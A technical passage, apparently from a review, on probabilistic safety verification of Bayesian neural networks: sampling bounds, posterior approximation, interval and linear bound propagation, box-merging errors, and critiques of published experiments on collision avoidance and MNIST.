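Unlike Lechner and colleagues, Webb and colleagues argue that a non-zero risk is acceptable in most practical applications, so it is enough to show that the probability of a violation is below a threshold. They also use the example of an autonomous vehicle, and think that training a perfectly robust object classifier for it is almost certainly infeasible.

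Civil aviation has long used such thresholds. The European certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, require catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable, which the accompanying guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour or less. They also require that no single failure cause such a condition, however unlikely that failure is. P_safe cannot be compared directly with this limit because it is not a rate per hour. Still, the aviation rule shows that the acceptable risk can be far smaller than anything a few hundred sampled networks can support.

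### When the samples depend on each other

The Chernoff bound and the rule of three require independent samples. Gaussian variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout provide them, but HMC does not, because it starts each sample from the previous one. If the chain moves slowly, hundreds of samples may include only a few substantially different networks.

Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's lemma for general Markov chains and its applications to statistical learning*, worked out how many more samples a chain needs. Their result uses a number λ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the chain remembers its past. The difference 1 − λ is the spectral gap, and a larger gap means that the chain forgets its starting point faster. For a chain that has already reached its long-run distribution, the Chernoff sample size becomes

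n > ((1 + λ)/(1 − λ)) · ln(2/γ)/(2θ²)

At θ = γ = 0.075, this gives the usual 292 samples when λ is 0, 5,546 when λ is 0.9, and about 58,000 when λ is 0.99. Fan and colleagues show that the extra factor cannot be smaller in general, using the example of a chain that repeats its current position with probability λ and otherwise makes an independent draw.

Gyori and Paulin (2014), in *Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, address the simpler task of deciding whether a probability lies above or below a threshold. When the spectral gap is 0.1, their bound requires about 12,000 samples to decide whether P_safe is at least 0.95 or at most 0.85 with a 5 per cent chance of error. They also discard at least the first 30/gap steps, here 300, so that the chain can approach its long-run distribution.

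Their sequential version can stop earlier if the answer is clear. It checks the results only at widely spaced points, and the proof adds up the chances of error at all of these points. This step is missing for the loop of Cardelli and colleagues.

Both results depend on the spectral gap, which is often unknown in practice. Gyori and Paulin estimate it from the chain's own output. That is risky for a neural network, whose posterior can have many separate peaks. A chain that has never left one peak may appear to move quickly, and its output contains no sign of the peaks it has missed.

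A more common measure is the effective sample size, the number of independent draws whose average would have the same variance. In Fan and colleagues' example with λ = 0.9, 1,900 samples are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. For safety, the effective sample size has to be calculated from the sequence of safe and unsafe results, since individual weights may mix faster or slower than that sequence does. The effective sample size is itself an estimate, so using it in the Chernoff bound gives a reasonable approximation but not a proof.

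A sample can also be biased even when its effective sample size is large. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) describes a fast sampler that starts from trained networks, runs short chains and omits the usual correction for numerical error. According to the paper, these choices bias the distribution of the samples but make sampling more stable and raise the effective sample size.

Cardelli and colleagues ran HMC with five steps of size 0.01 between samples. If the momenta had the usual unit variance, a weight would move by roughly 0.05 between samples, which is one-twentieth of the prior standard deviation on the fully connected layers. Successive samples are then probably similar unless the posterior is much narrower than the prior. They report no effective sample size, so it is unclear whether 292 HMC samples are enough for the stated error and confidence.

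One way around the problem is to treat the stored HMC samples as the BNN itself. If the deployed system picks one weight vector at random from a stored list, random draws from that list are independent, so the Chernoff bound applies. If the list has only a few hundred vectors, a verifier can check them all and, if it reaches a result for each, find the exact proportion that are safe. It remains uncertain how well the list represents the posterior.

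### How close is the approximation to the posterior?

Sampling measures safety under an approximate posterior. The bounds proved by Wicker and colleagues also depend on an approximate posterior, in their case a Gaussian q. Neither method can give the probability that the weights are unsafe given the training data, because that would require the exact posterior.

By Pinsker's inequality, P_safe under q differs from P_safe under the exact posterior by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For this bound to guarantee a difference below 0.075, the divergence must be at most 0.011, which is a very strict requirement for a distribution over thousands or millions of weights. Variational inference reduces the divergence but doesn't determine its value, because calculating it would require the posterior's unknown normalizing constant.

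Small errors in the estimated spread of the weights matter most for rare failures. In the running example, an approximation with a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.2 would put the share of unsafe networks at 0.77 per cent instead of 3.45 per cent. In the one-in-a-million version, the approximation has a standard deviation of 0.0765. If the exact posterior's were 0.1, the true failure probability would be about 140 times higher, and we could not detect this however many samples we drew from the approximation.

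Recent work gives little reason to think current approximations are accurate enough for such claims. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats a 2021 study using HMC on the full training set as the reference and reports that approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from its results. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that variational inference and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a peak of the posterior, can give misleading uncertainty ranges even with unlimited data.

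The quality of the approximation also depends on the task. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) reports tests on artificial data drawn from a BNN's own prior, so a wrong prior could not explain any error. All the methods tested became less accurate as the assumed noise in the data shrank, especially variational methods that use a single Gaussian over the weights.

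HMC is not always a reliable reference either. According to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), some chains in the 2021 study needed more than 60 million passes through the training set of a standard image dataset, and later researchers questioned whether even those chains had explored the whole posterior.

In *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sheinkman and Wade (2025) compared HMC with variational inference on a curve-fitting task with 500 training points. With one hidden layer, HMC made more accurate predictions at every width tested, but it understated the uncertainty more than variational inference did. They suggest that the HMC chains may have failed to move between separate parts of the posterior.

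Variational inference failed in a different way. In networks with 1,000 or 2,000 hidden units and a sigmoid activation, its predictions fell back to those of the prior, as if there had been no training data. This did not happen with the more common ReLU activation. A P_safe estimate for one of these sigmoid networks could meet its error bound and still give almost no information about what the network had learned.

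In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) drew up to ten million samples from small BNNs and found that networks with more weights than they need have smoother, better-connected posteriors. In two test cases, the quality of the averaged predictions levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains. This supports sampling as a practical way to make predictions, but an average can level off long before the sample contains any of the rare weights that make a network unsafe.

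### Even the exact posterior is not an accident rate

Even an exact posterior would depend on the chosen prior and likelihood. Kobialka and colleagues show that this dependence persists in large networks. Many combinations of weight changes leave the outputs on the training data unchanged, and along those directions the posterior is about as wide as the prior. These changes may still alter the output for a perturbed input outside the training data. P_safe can therefore depend on the width of the prior, which the designer often picked for convenience.

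P_safe also does not depend on how often the inputs in T occur. In the running example, most of the unsafe networks fail only for inputs close to 1.1. If inputs were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1 and the system drew a new weight for each, about 1 per cent of outputs would exceed the limit of 1.5. An attacker who always supplied the input 1.1 would raise this to 3.45 per cent. Inputs above 1.1 could raise it further, and the guarantee does not cover them because they lie outside T.

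## How can a lower bound on safety be proved?

A proof that one sampled network is safe covers a single point in weight space. Under a continuous posterior, each point has probability zero, so no finite number of such proofs can give a lower bound on P_safe above zero. In their 2020 paper, Wicker and colleagues therefore verify boxes of weights. A box gives each weight a lower and an upper limit and contains every network whose weights stay within those limits. If a proof shows that every network in the box is safe for all inputs in T, the box is a safe weight set, and its posterior probability counts towards P_safe.

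The method still draws weights from the posterior, but only to decide where to place the boxes. The statistical approach estimates P_safe from the sample itself, so an unlucky sample can make the estimate too high. Here, an unlucky sample leads to boxes that fail the check or have little probability, so the bound is low but still valid. The bound has no error θ or failure probability γ. The draws don't need to be independent, and a user could even place the boxes by hand.

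Wicker and colleagues point out in their 2023 version of the method that the proved bound may stay below P_safe however many boxes the user tries. This is because the check on each box is approximate and can reject safe boxes. A statistical estimate, by contrast, approaches P_safe as the sample grows if the check on each network is exact.

### The probability of a box

Suppose the approximate posterior is a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, with mean μ_j and variance Σ_j for weight j. The probability that one weight lies between two limits comes from the normal distribution, and the probability of a box is the product of these numbers over all weights. If no two boxes overlap, their probabilities add up. For M safe boxes in a network with n weights, this gives

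P_safe(T,S) ≥ Σ_{i=1..M} Π_{j=1..n} ½ · [erf((μ_j − l_ij)/√(2Σ_j)) − erf((μ_j − u_ij)/√(2Σ_j))]

Here l_ij and u_ij are the limits of weight j in box i. The error function, erf, is a rescaled version of the normal distribution function Φ, so each factor is the probability that weight j lies between its limits.

The running example has one weight, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, so each box is an interval and the product has one factor. All weights up to 1.364 are safe. The widest safe interval centred on the mean runs from 0.636 to 1.364 and has probability 0.931. This probability is a valid lower bound, but it leaves out the safe weights below 0.636. Adding the interval from 0.2 to 0.636 brings the bound to within 0.0001 of the true value, 0.9655. No set of safe, non-overlapping intervals can give a bound above the true value.

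### Interval bound propagation

To prove a box safe, a verifier has to show that the inequalities defining S hold for every x in T and every w in the box. In an ordinary network, the weights are constants, so the input to each neuron is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. In a box, both the weights and the outputs vary. The input to neuron i is

ζ_i = Σ_j W_ij · z_j + b_i

where z_j is the output of neuron j in the previous layer, W_ij is a weight and b_i is a bias, a constant shift that also has a distribution. Each term is now a product of two uncertain numbers.

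Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each product W·z separately. The product is linear in z when W is fixed and linear in W when z is fixed, so its lowest and highest values occur at two of the four corners, W^L·z^L, W^L·z^U, W^U·z^L and W^U·z^U, where L and U mark the lower and upper limits. IBP adds the lowest values to the lower limit of the bias, and the highest values to the upper limit. Common activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both sums gives an interval for the neuron's output, which the next layer takes as input.

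Take a neuron with two inputs and these intervals:

| Term | Weight | Input | Four corners | Interval for the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.9, 1.1] | 0.72, 0.88, 1.08, 1.32 | [0.72, 1.32] |
| Second | [−1, 0.5] | [−0.3, 0.4] | 0.3, −0.4, −0.15, 0.2 | [−0.4, 0.3] |

The highest value in the second row comes from multiplying the two lower limits, because both are negative. With a bias between −0.1 and 0.1, the input to the neuron lies between 0.72 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.22 and 1.32 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.72. A ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, leaves this interval unchanged.

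These limits are exact, because every weight and every input appears only once. The limits for later layers are less precise, because the neurons feeding them depend on the same inputs. Suppose two hidden neurons compute w₁x and w₂x, and the output is the first minus the second. If x, w₁ and w₂ all lie between 0.9 and 1.1, each neuron's output lies between 0.81 and 1.21, so IBP bounds the difference by −0.4 and 0.4. But reaching either limit would require x to be 0.9 in one neuron and 1.1 in the other. The difference equals x(w₁ − w₂), which stays between −0.22 and 0.22.

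Wicker and colleagues remove part of this error in the last layer by bounding the safety inequality directly instead of each output separately. Suppose a last hidden neuron z lies between 1 and 2, the favoured class has score v₁z with v₁ between 1.0 and 1.1, and the rival has score v₂z with v₂ between 0.8 and 0.9. Separate bounds allow a favoured score as low as 1.0 and a rival score as high as 1.8, so the check is inconclusive. But v₁ − v₂ is at least 0.1 and z is at least 1, so the favoured class always leads by at least 0.1.

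### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation (LBP) encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs and weights, which preserves some of the dependence that IBP discards. The products need their own linear bounds, for which the 2020 method uses inequalities published by McCormick in 1976. Since W is at least W^L and z is at least z^L, the product (W − W^L)(z − z^L) cannot be negative. Multiplying it out gives a lower bound on W·z, and (W^U − W)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives an upper bound:

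W·z ≥ W^L·z + z^L·W − W^L·z^L

W·z ≤ W^U·z + z^L·W − W^U·z^L

Both right-hand sides are linear in W and z. In the example with two hidden neurons, subtracting the upper bound on w₂x from the lower bound on w₁x gives

w₁x − w₂x ≥ −0.2x + 0.9(w₁ − w₂) + 0.18

The right-hand side has an exact lower limit of −0.22 and an exact upper limit of 0.22 over the permitted ranges.

Activation functions also need linear bounds. If the input ζ to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, the output is at least ζ and at most 0.75ζ + 0.75, the line joining the function's values at the two ends. LBP substitutes such bounds layer by layer until it has a linear function of x and all the weights. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box because each variable can be set separately to whichever limit gives the lower value.

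LBP is usually tighter than IBP, but not always. For the second product in the table, McCormick's lower bound is −0.85, while the four corners give the exact minimum of −0.4. LBP also takes longer, since with K hidden layers its computing time grows with K² times the size of the largest weight matrix, compared with K times that size for IBP.

### The algorithm

The user chooses a number of samples N and a weight margin, which sets the size of the boxes. The 2020 paper writes this margin as γ, but r is used here because γ already stands for a failure probability. The algorithm has five steps:

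1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it that extends r times the variance of each weight in both directions.
3. Propagate T and the box through the network with IBP or LBP.
4. Keep the box if the resulting outputs satisfy all the inequalities that define S, and discard it otherwise. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until N boxes have been tried.
5. Merge overlapping boxes and add up the probabilities of the boxes that remain.

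In the running example, the variance is 0.04, so r = 2.5 gives intervals that extend 0.1 to each side. Suppose the first four draws are 1.05, 0.8, 1.3 and 1.12. The interval around 1.3 reaches 1.4, which allows an output of 1.54, so the algorithm discards this interval, even though most of the weights in it are safe. The other three pass. The intervals around 1.05 and 1.12 overlap and merge into one from 0.95 to 1.22, with probability 0.463. The interval from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.242, for a bound of 0.705. More draws would raise the bound. Adding the three probabilities without merging would count the overlap twice and give 0.938.

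Larger boxes contain more probability but are more likely to fail. A single margin may also suit one input well and another badly, so *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) expands the boxes step by step. Any rule for choosing boxes works, since the proof depends only on the check. The unit of the margin is easy to get wrong because the pseudocode of both versions multiplies r by the variance, whereas the experiments in the 2023 version state the margin in standard deviations. In the running example, a margin of 2.5 standard deviations would extend the box by 0.5 on each side instead of 0.1.

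### Does merging overlapping boxes preserve the proof?

With one weight, merging two overlapping intervals is harmless because it gives a longer interval that the verifier has already covered. With two or more weights, the union of two overlapping boxes is usually not a box. Wicker and colleagues write only that they merge the boxes "iteratively over each dimension", which could mean two things.

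If merging means replacing two boxes with the smallest box that contains both, the merged box can include unverified weights. Consider a network f(x) = wx + b, where w and b are independent standard normal variables. Let T contain only the input 1, and let outputs of at most 1 be safe. A sampled network is then safe exactly when w + b ≤ 1, so P_safe is 0.760. Suppose the algorithm draws the points (0.4, −1.4) and (−1.4, 0.4) and extends a box by 1 in every direction around each. The largest output in each box is 1.4 − 0.4 = 1, so both pass verification. The boxes overlap in a small square, and their union has probability 0.429.

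In the smallest box containing both, w and b each range from −2.4 to 1.4. This box has probability 0.830, which is higher than P_safe and therefore not a lower bound. The error comes from the corner where both weights are large, which neither original box contains. The paper's proof that the algorithm returns a lower bound combines its results on boxes, IBP and LBP, but doesn't address the merging step.

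Merging could also mean cutting the overlapping boxes into pieces that don't overlap. This preserves the proof, because every piece lies inside a verified box. But cutting one box out of another can leave two pieces for every weight, and a network can have hundreds of thousands of weights. A simpler fix is to verify each enlarged box again and keep the original boxes if verification fails. Discarding boxes until no two overlap also works, but it gives a weaker lower bound.

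The 2023 version drops the merging step. It assumes for simplicity that the boxes don't overlap and refers the general case to the Bonferroni inequalities, which correct a sum of probabilities for overlaps. The formula printed there has the wrong signs and refers to unions of boxes where it needs intersections. The standard form is

P(H₁ ∪ … ∪ H_M) ≥ Σ_i P(H_i) − Σ_{i<j} P(H_i ∩ H_j)

The intersection of two boxes is also a box, so the Gaussian formula applies to every term. For the two boxes above, the inequality gives the correct value of 0.429. With many heavily overlapping boxes, the subtracted terms can make the bound negative, and the single most probable box then gives a better bound. The 2023 experiments use only 3 to 10 samples, few enough to include all higher-order overlaps and calculate the union's probability exactly.

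Other methods avoid overlaps from the start. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) repeatedly subdivides a large region, so the pieces meet only at their faces, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. In the federated setting, Kebriaei has each party build non-overlapping boxes for its own weights. If the parties' posteriors are independent, the probability of a combination of boxes is the product of the individual probabilities. The bound includes only combinations that yield a provably safe merged network.

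### Experiments with the 2020 algorithm

Wicker and colleagues began with a curve-fitting task, training a BNN with 128 hidden neurons on noisy data from y = x³. They asked whether its output would stay within a given band over a short range of inputs. The proved bounds were highest where the curve was flat. In an example around x = 0, more samples and larger boxes both raised the bound, and LBP always gave slightly higher values than IBP. They also report that bounds fell when the input range or the output band became wider. The claim about the output band must be a mistake, because accepting a wider band of outputs cannot make a safe network unsafe.

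The second task was vertical collision avoidance for aircraft. The BNN had four inputs, 512 hidden neurons and nine possible advisories, and reached 91 per cent accuracy. Two of the properties required the network to recommend a descent (or a climb) of at least 1,500 feet per minute everywhere in the input region, and the other two required it never to recommend one there.

| Property | Samples | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time |
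|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always descend | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| Always climb | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never descend | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never climb | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

LBP took about five times as long, but it reduced the probability left unproved from 2.6 to 2.0 per cent for the first property and from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent for the second. The input region for each property consists of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues bounded the probability of failure on each box and added the three results, which is valid but counts a network more than once if it fails on several boxes.

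Whether these bounds are proved depends on how the software merged overlapping boxes. The network's layer sizes give it 7,177 weights and biases. If the boxes are about equally wide for every weight, measured in standard deviations, then 10,500 non-overlapping boxes could reach a total of 0.97 only if at least one extended 3.2 standard deviations or more in each direction. Two boxes of that size around random draws overlap with a probability of about 96 per cent, so the bounds must come from overlapping boxes. They may still be correct, but the paper does not give enough detail to establish that.

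The largest experiments used the MNIST digits. For a BNN with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, IBP gave a bound above 0.9 for more than half of the 100 test images. The permitted change per pixel was ε = 0.001 for networks with two hidden layers and 0.025 for those with one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, 0.001 is about a quarter of the step between adjacent 8-bit grey levels. The only 8-bit image within that range is the original, so the two-layer result does not cover any visible change to a stored image.

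Wicker and colleagues also compared the average bound with an estimate from 500 sampled networks. For a network with two layers of 512 neurons and about 670,000 weights and biases, the bound was within 5 per cent of the estimate. The comparison helps check the software, because an invalid merge could push the bound above the estimate. However, averages over 100 images could hide errors on individual ones.

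### Adding an upper bound

A low lower bound can mean that the BNN is unsafe or that the verifier failed to prove it safe. The 2023 version addresses this by also looking for boxes that contain only unsafe networks. It attacks each sampled network to find an input in T that produces an unsafe output, then uses IBP or LBP to check whether every network in the surrounding box also gives an unsafe output at that input. One input is enough because a network is unsafe if it fails anywhere in T. Subtracting the total probability of the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper bound on P_safe.

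In the running example, the attack finds x = 1.1. At this input, every weight between 1.37 and 1.8 produces an output above 1.5. This interval has probability 0.032, so P_safe is at most 0.968. The two safe intervals from earlier give a lower bound of 0.9654, so P_safe lies between 0.9654 and 0.968.

Wicker and colleagues applied both bounds to a horizontal collision-avoidance system of 40 BNNs, dividing the input space into about 1.8 million regions. They report a lower bound above 0.98 for 74 per cent of the regions and an upper bound below 0.05 for about 20 per cent, leaving about 6 per cent undecided. The calculation took 61 hours.

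The stated settings cannot produce the lower bounds. The experiment used five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations from a sampled weight vector. Under the Gaussian formula, a box of that width has a probability of at most 0.9876 per weight. The networks had more than 1,000 weights, so a whole box would have a probability below four in a million, and five boxes could not give a lower bound of 0.98. Either the boxes were much wider than stated or the software calculated their probability differently.

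### Posteriors that are not Gaussian

The box probabilities can be calculated exactly only if the approximate posterior has a suitable formula. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout or a Gaussian with correlated weights, the 2020 method estimates them by Monte Carlo sampling. The verifier still proves that every network in the boxes is safe, but the total probability of the boxes is known only to within some error, at a given confidence level.

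This sampling takes far less computing time than the statistical method for P_safe, because each draw only requires comparing the weights with the limits of the boxes. By the Chernoff bound, 18,445 independent draws are enough to estimate the total probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. An estimate of 0.931 would then show, with the same confidence, that P_safe is at least 0.921.

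These draws should be separate from the ones used to place the boxes. Wicker and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both, but the centre of an accepted box always lies inside that box. If 90 per cent of the sampled boxes pass, reusing the same draws gives an estimate of at least 0.9, however little probability the boxes contain.

For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the 2023 version avoids this estimate by treating the stored list of samples as the BNN itself. Each box then becomes a single point whose probability is its share of the list, and the lower bound is the proportion of stored networks that the verifier proves safe.

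## How tight are the proved bounds in larger networks?

A proved lower bound can fall short of P_safe for two reasons. Safe weights outside every verified box add nothing to the bound. IBP and LBP can also compute output limits so far apart that a box containing only safe networks fails the check. Both problems get worse as networks grow, because the posterior spreads over more dimensions with more weights, and the limits can widen further with each added layer.

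### One box in many dimensions

In a Gaussian posterior with independent weights, each weight has the same probability, p_k, of lying within k standard deviations of its mean. A single box centred on the posterior mean and extending k standard deviations in both directions for each of n weights therefore has probability p_kⁿ. For the box to hold 90 per cent of the posterior, p_k must equal 0.9^(1/n).

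| Weights | k needed for 90% | Probability of a box with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 4.41 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1 million | 5.32 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ |

To hold the same probability, a box for a million weights needs to be only 37 per cent wider per weight than a box for a thousand. But if the width is fixed, the probability falls exponentially with the number of weights, as Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio point out in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024).

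Adding more boxes of the same size does not solve this problem. With 10,000 weights and k = 3, it would take about 500 billion boxes to reach 0.9, even if none of them overlapped. When boxes extend a fixed number of standard deviations, the number of samples has to grow faster than quadratically with the number of hidden neurons, contrary to what Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2023.

The boxes therefore have to be wide, and a wide box contains extreme networks. Suppose the output is the sum of 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, and outputs of at most 1 are safe. The sum has a standard deviation of 0.316, so P_safe is 0.9992. If a box extends k standard deviations either side of each weight's mean, its largest output is 10k, reached when every weight is at its upper limit. The box is safe only if k is at most 0.1, so its probability is at most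 about 10⁻¹⁰⁹⁹. Smaller weights only lower the output, so the box doesn't need lower limits, but removing them raises the probability to just 10⁻²⁶⁸.

IBP is exact for this network, so a better verifier would make no difference. The wide box contains unsafe networks, in a corner where the posterior has almost no probability. Batten and colleagues expect tighter verification to ease the problem of scale. It would certify safe boxes that IBP or LBP wrongly rejects, but it can't certify a box that contains unsafe networks.

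### Narrow posteriors and small perturbations

A narrow posterior makes the bound useful again. In the same example, a box with k = 3.88 passes if the standard deviation of each weight is at most 0.00026. The limit of 1 then lies more than 120 standard deviations above the average output. The proved lower bound is 0.9, although the BNN will practically never produce an unsafe network.

Small perturbations help in a similar way. The input region and the weight box both move the outputs towards the edge of S, so a smaller ε allows a wider weight box.

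The MNIST networks from the 2020 experiments benefit from both effects. Batten and colleagues report that the weights in these networks have standard deviations of about 10⁻⁵. For a network with 670,000 weights, a box holding 90 per cent of such a posterior extends about 0.00005 from each mean. If the pixel values of a digit add up to 100, moving the weights within the box changes the input to a first-layer neuron by at most 0.005, not counting the bias. With standard deviations of 10⁻³, the change could reach 0.5.

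Networks drawn from such a narrow posterior are almost identical, so either nearly all of them are safe or nearly all are unsafe. Consistent with this, for a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, 89.1 per cent of the correctly classified images had a bound above 99.9 per cent or below 0.1 per cent. A high bound for one of these large networks is therefore close to a robustness proof for a single network with fixed weights. It gives little reason to expect a high bound when the posterior is wide enough to express real uncertainty.

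### A mistake in the 2020 software

The software that accompanied the 2020 paper also overstated the bounds. Batten and colleagues found that the code merged the intervals that the verified boxes allowed for each weight, then multiplied the resulting probabilities, instead of calculating the probability of each box before combining the boxes.

This counts combinations that the verifier never checked, such as the first weight from one box with the second weight from another. In the earlier example of f(x) = wx + b with two overlapping boxes, the code's rule gives 0.830, but P_safe is 0.760. With thousands of small boxes, the merged intervals cover almost the whole range of each weight. The product can then be close to 1 even if the boxes together contain almost none of the posterior probability.

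Batten and colleagues call the published values large overestimates. The vertical collision-avoidance bounds of 0.97 and above are therefore not proved, although the BNN may well be that safe. The mistake does not explain the 0.98 reported in 2023 for horizontal collision avoidance, because even the faulty rule would give only about 0.1 at the stated settings.

### Reading the gap between the two bounds

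The upper bound that Wicker and colleagues get from provably unsafe boxes is valid even if the attack used to compute it is weak. A weak attack only raises the bound, because it leaves some unsafe boxes unproved.

The gap between the bounds is the posterior probability of all the weights that lie in neither kind of box:

upper bound − lower bound = 1 − P(safe boxes) − P(unsafe boxes)

The gap between the lower and upper bounds was about 0.003 in the running example. P_safe certainly lies between the bounds, but they are not a confidence interval and give no reason to expect it near the middle rather than the ends. Safe and unsafe boxes both lose probability as the number of dimensions grows, so in high dimensions small boxes give a lower bound near 0 and an upper bound near 1, whether or not the BNN is safe.

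Drawing more boxes may not close the gap, because even shrinking a weight box to a single point doesn't shrink T or the error it causes. For example, when the earlier network for w₁x − w₂x has both weights equal to 1 and x is between 0.9 and 1.1, its output is always 0, but IBP can only place it between −0.2 and 0.2. If outputs above 0.1 are unsafe, IBP can't prove this network safe, however small the weight box around it. LBP would succeed here, but it has errors on other networks. Proofs of unsafety don't have this problem, because they use a single input.

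In horizontal collision avoidance, 77.9 per cent of the regions where the correct advice was "clear of conflict" were proved safe, 21.1 per cent were proved unsafe and 0.9 per cent stayed undecided. For "strong left", the figures were 53.4, 34.0 and 12.5 per cent. A region may be undecided because its bounds are loose or because its P_safe really lies between the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.98.

The system was 92 per cent accurate, and 74 per cent of all regions were proved safe. Wicker and colleagues concluded that roughly 18 per cent of its decisions were correct but not robust. That conclusion assumes that every undecided region is unsafe. Taken at face value, the bounds support a range of about 12 to 18 per cent for that share.

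### Wider, deeper and convolutional networks

The two bounds can also show how much perturbation a BNN tolerates. Wicker and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which the lower bound exceeded 0.7 and the smallest ε at which the upper bound fell below 0.7. For a BNN that predicts concrete strength, these values were typically about 0.03 and 0.06. For one that predicts a power plant's output, they were roughly 0.18 and 0.32. Both networks had a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, and computing each bound took less than two seconds.

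On MNIST, the gap between the two bounds on ε grew with the width and depth of the network. The smallest ε proved unsafe rose sharply with depth, while the largest ε proved safe changed less.

Depth reduces the lower bound more than width does. With ordinary training and ε = 0.001, MNIST networks with one hidden layer keep average lower bounds above 0.7 at every width tested, but adding layers reduces the bounds. Robust training, which builds the worst output over a region into the likelihood, makes networks much easier to verify. At ε = 0.03, the bounds for networks trained this way begin to fall only with three wide layers.

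The largest network in the 2023 experiments was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters across the whole image. It had 471,000 parameters and distinguished two kinds of traffic sign in colour images with 2,352 input values. Wicker and colleagues report certifying 53.8 per cent of 250 images for changes of up to 2/255. This result is for the BNN's averaged prediction, so it is not a bound on P_safe.

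Robust training also greatly reduced accuracy. The network classified only 72 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 98 per cent after ordinary training. With ordinary training, however, Wicker and colleagues could not certify any of the images.

Like the horizontal collision-avoidance bounds, several of these figures cannot come from the stated settings. The concrete network has about 1,000 weights, and the experiment used ten boxes that each extended two standard deviations from a sample. Each box has a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰, so ten of them cannot move either bound past 0.7. For the traffic-sign network, three boxes extending three standard deviations would contain less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰ of the probability under a Gaussian posterior with independent weights. Bounds on the averaged prediction would also be trivial, because they too weight each box by its probability.

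### Expanding the boxes step by step

Instead of fixing the box size in advance, Batten and colleagues let the verifier find it separately for each box. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), works as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior.
2. Build a small box around it that extends λ standard deviations in each direction.
3. Check the box with LBP. If it passes, extend it to 2λ standard deviations and check again, then to 3λ, and so on.
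4. When a box fails, keep the last one that passed.
5. Repeat for the chosen number of samples and calculate the probability of the union of the boxes.

Their other algorithm, Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE), also allows each side of a box to grow at its own rate. It uses the safety margin, which measures how far the output is from the edge of S:

1. Draw a weight vector and compute the gradient of the safety margin with respect to every weight, at the unperturbed input.
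2. If increasing a weight raises the margin, make the upper side of its interval grow faster by a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ is a positive number that the user chooses.
3. If increasing the weight lowers the margin, speed up the lower side instead. If the gradient is zero, speed up both sides.
4. Expand and check the box as in PIE, and keep the last one that passes.

Zero gradients are common in ReLU networks because a neuron with a negative input outputs zero, so small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the network's output. Larger changes may make the neuron's input positive, so the gradient is only a guide and the proof still depends on LBP.

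In the running example, every weight up to 1.364 is safe. Suppose the draw is 1.05 and λ = 0.5, so each step is 0.1. A fixed box from 0.95 to 1.15 has probability 0.372. PIE expands it to the interval from 0.75 to 1.35, with probability 0.854, and stops because the next step would reach 1.45. GIE detects that a smaller weight is safer, so with ρ = 1 it moves the lower limit by 0.2 per step and ends with the interval from 0.45 to 1.35. This single box gives a proved bound of 0.957, close to the true value of 0.9655.

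Batten and colleagues state that, for the same samples and the same λ, neither algorithm can give a bound lower than the one from fixed-size boxes. This is true of PIE, which starts with the fixed box and can only enlarge it. They say the proof for GIE is similar, but GIE starts with a larger box, which may fail where the fixed one passes.

Their own two-weight example is a counterexample. The network computes ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)) for the input 1, and outputs of at most 1 are safe. The sampled weights are w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 0.5, with standard deviations of 1, λ = 1 and ρ = 1. The largest output in the fixed box is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so that box passes. Both gradients are zero, so GIE begins with a box twice as wide, in which the output can reach 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75. The wider box fails, and GIE keeps nothing. Choosing a small λ makes such failures less likely.

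### What the expansion gains in practice

Batten and colleagues compared the algorithms on six MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, two of their own with wider posteriors, and one network for CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They allowed all three algorithms the same number of LBP calls per image, tuned the size of the fixed boxes, and corrected the mistake in the code. The table gives the average lower bound as a percentage. The weight counts include biases and follow from the layer sizes.

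| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | Weights | ε | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| MNIST 1 × 256 | 204,000 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| MNIST 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
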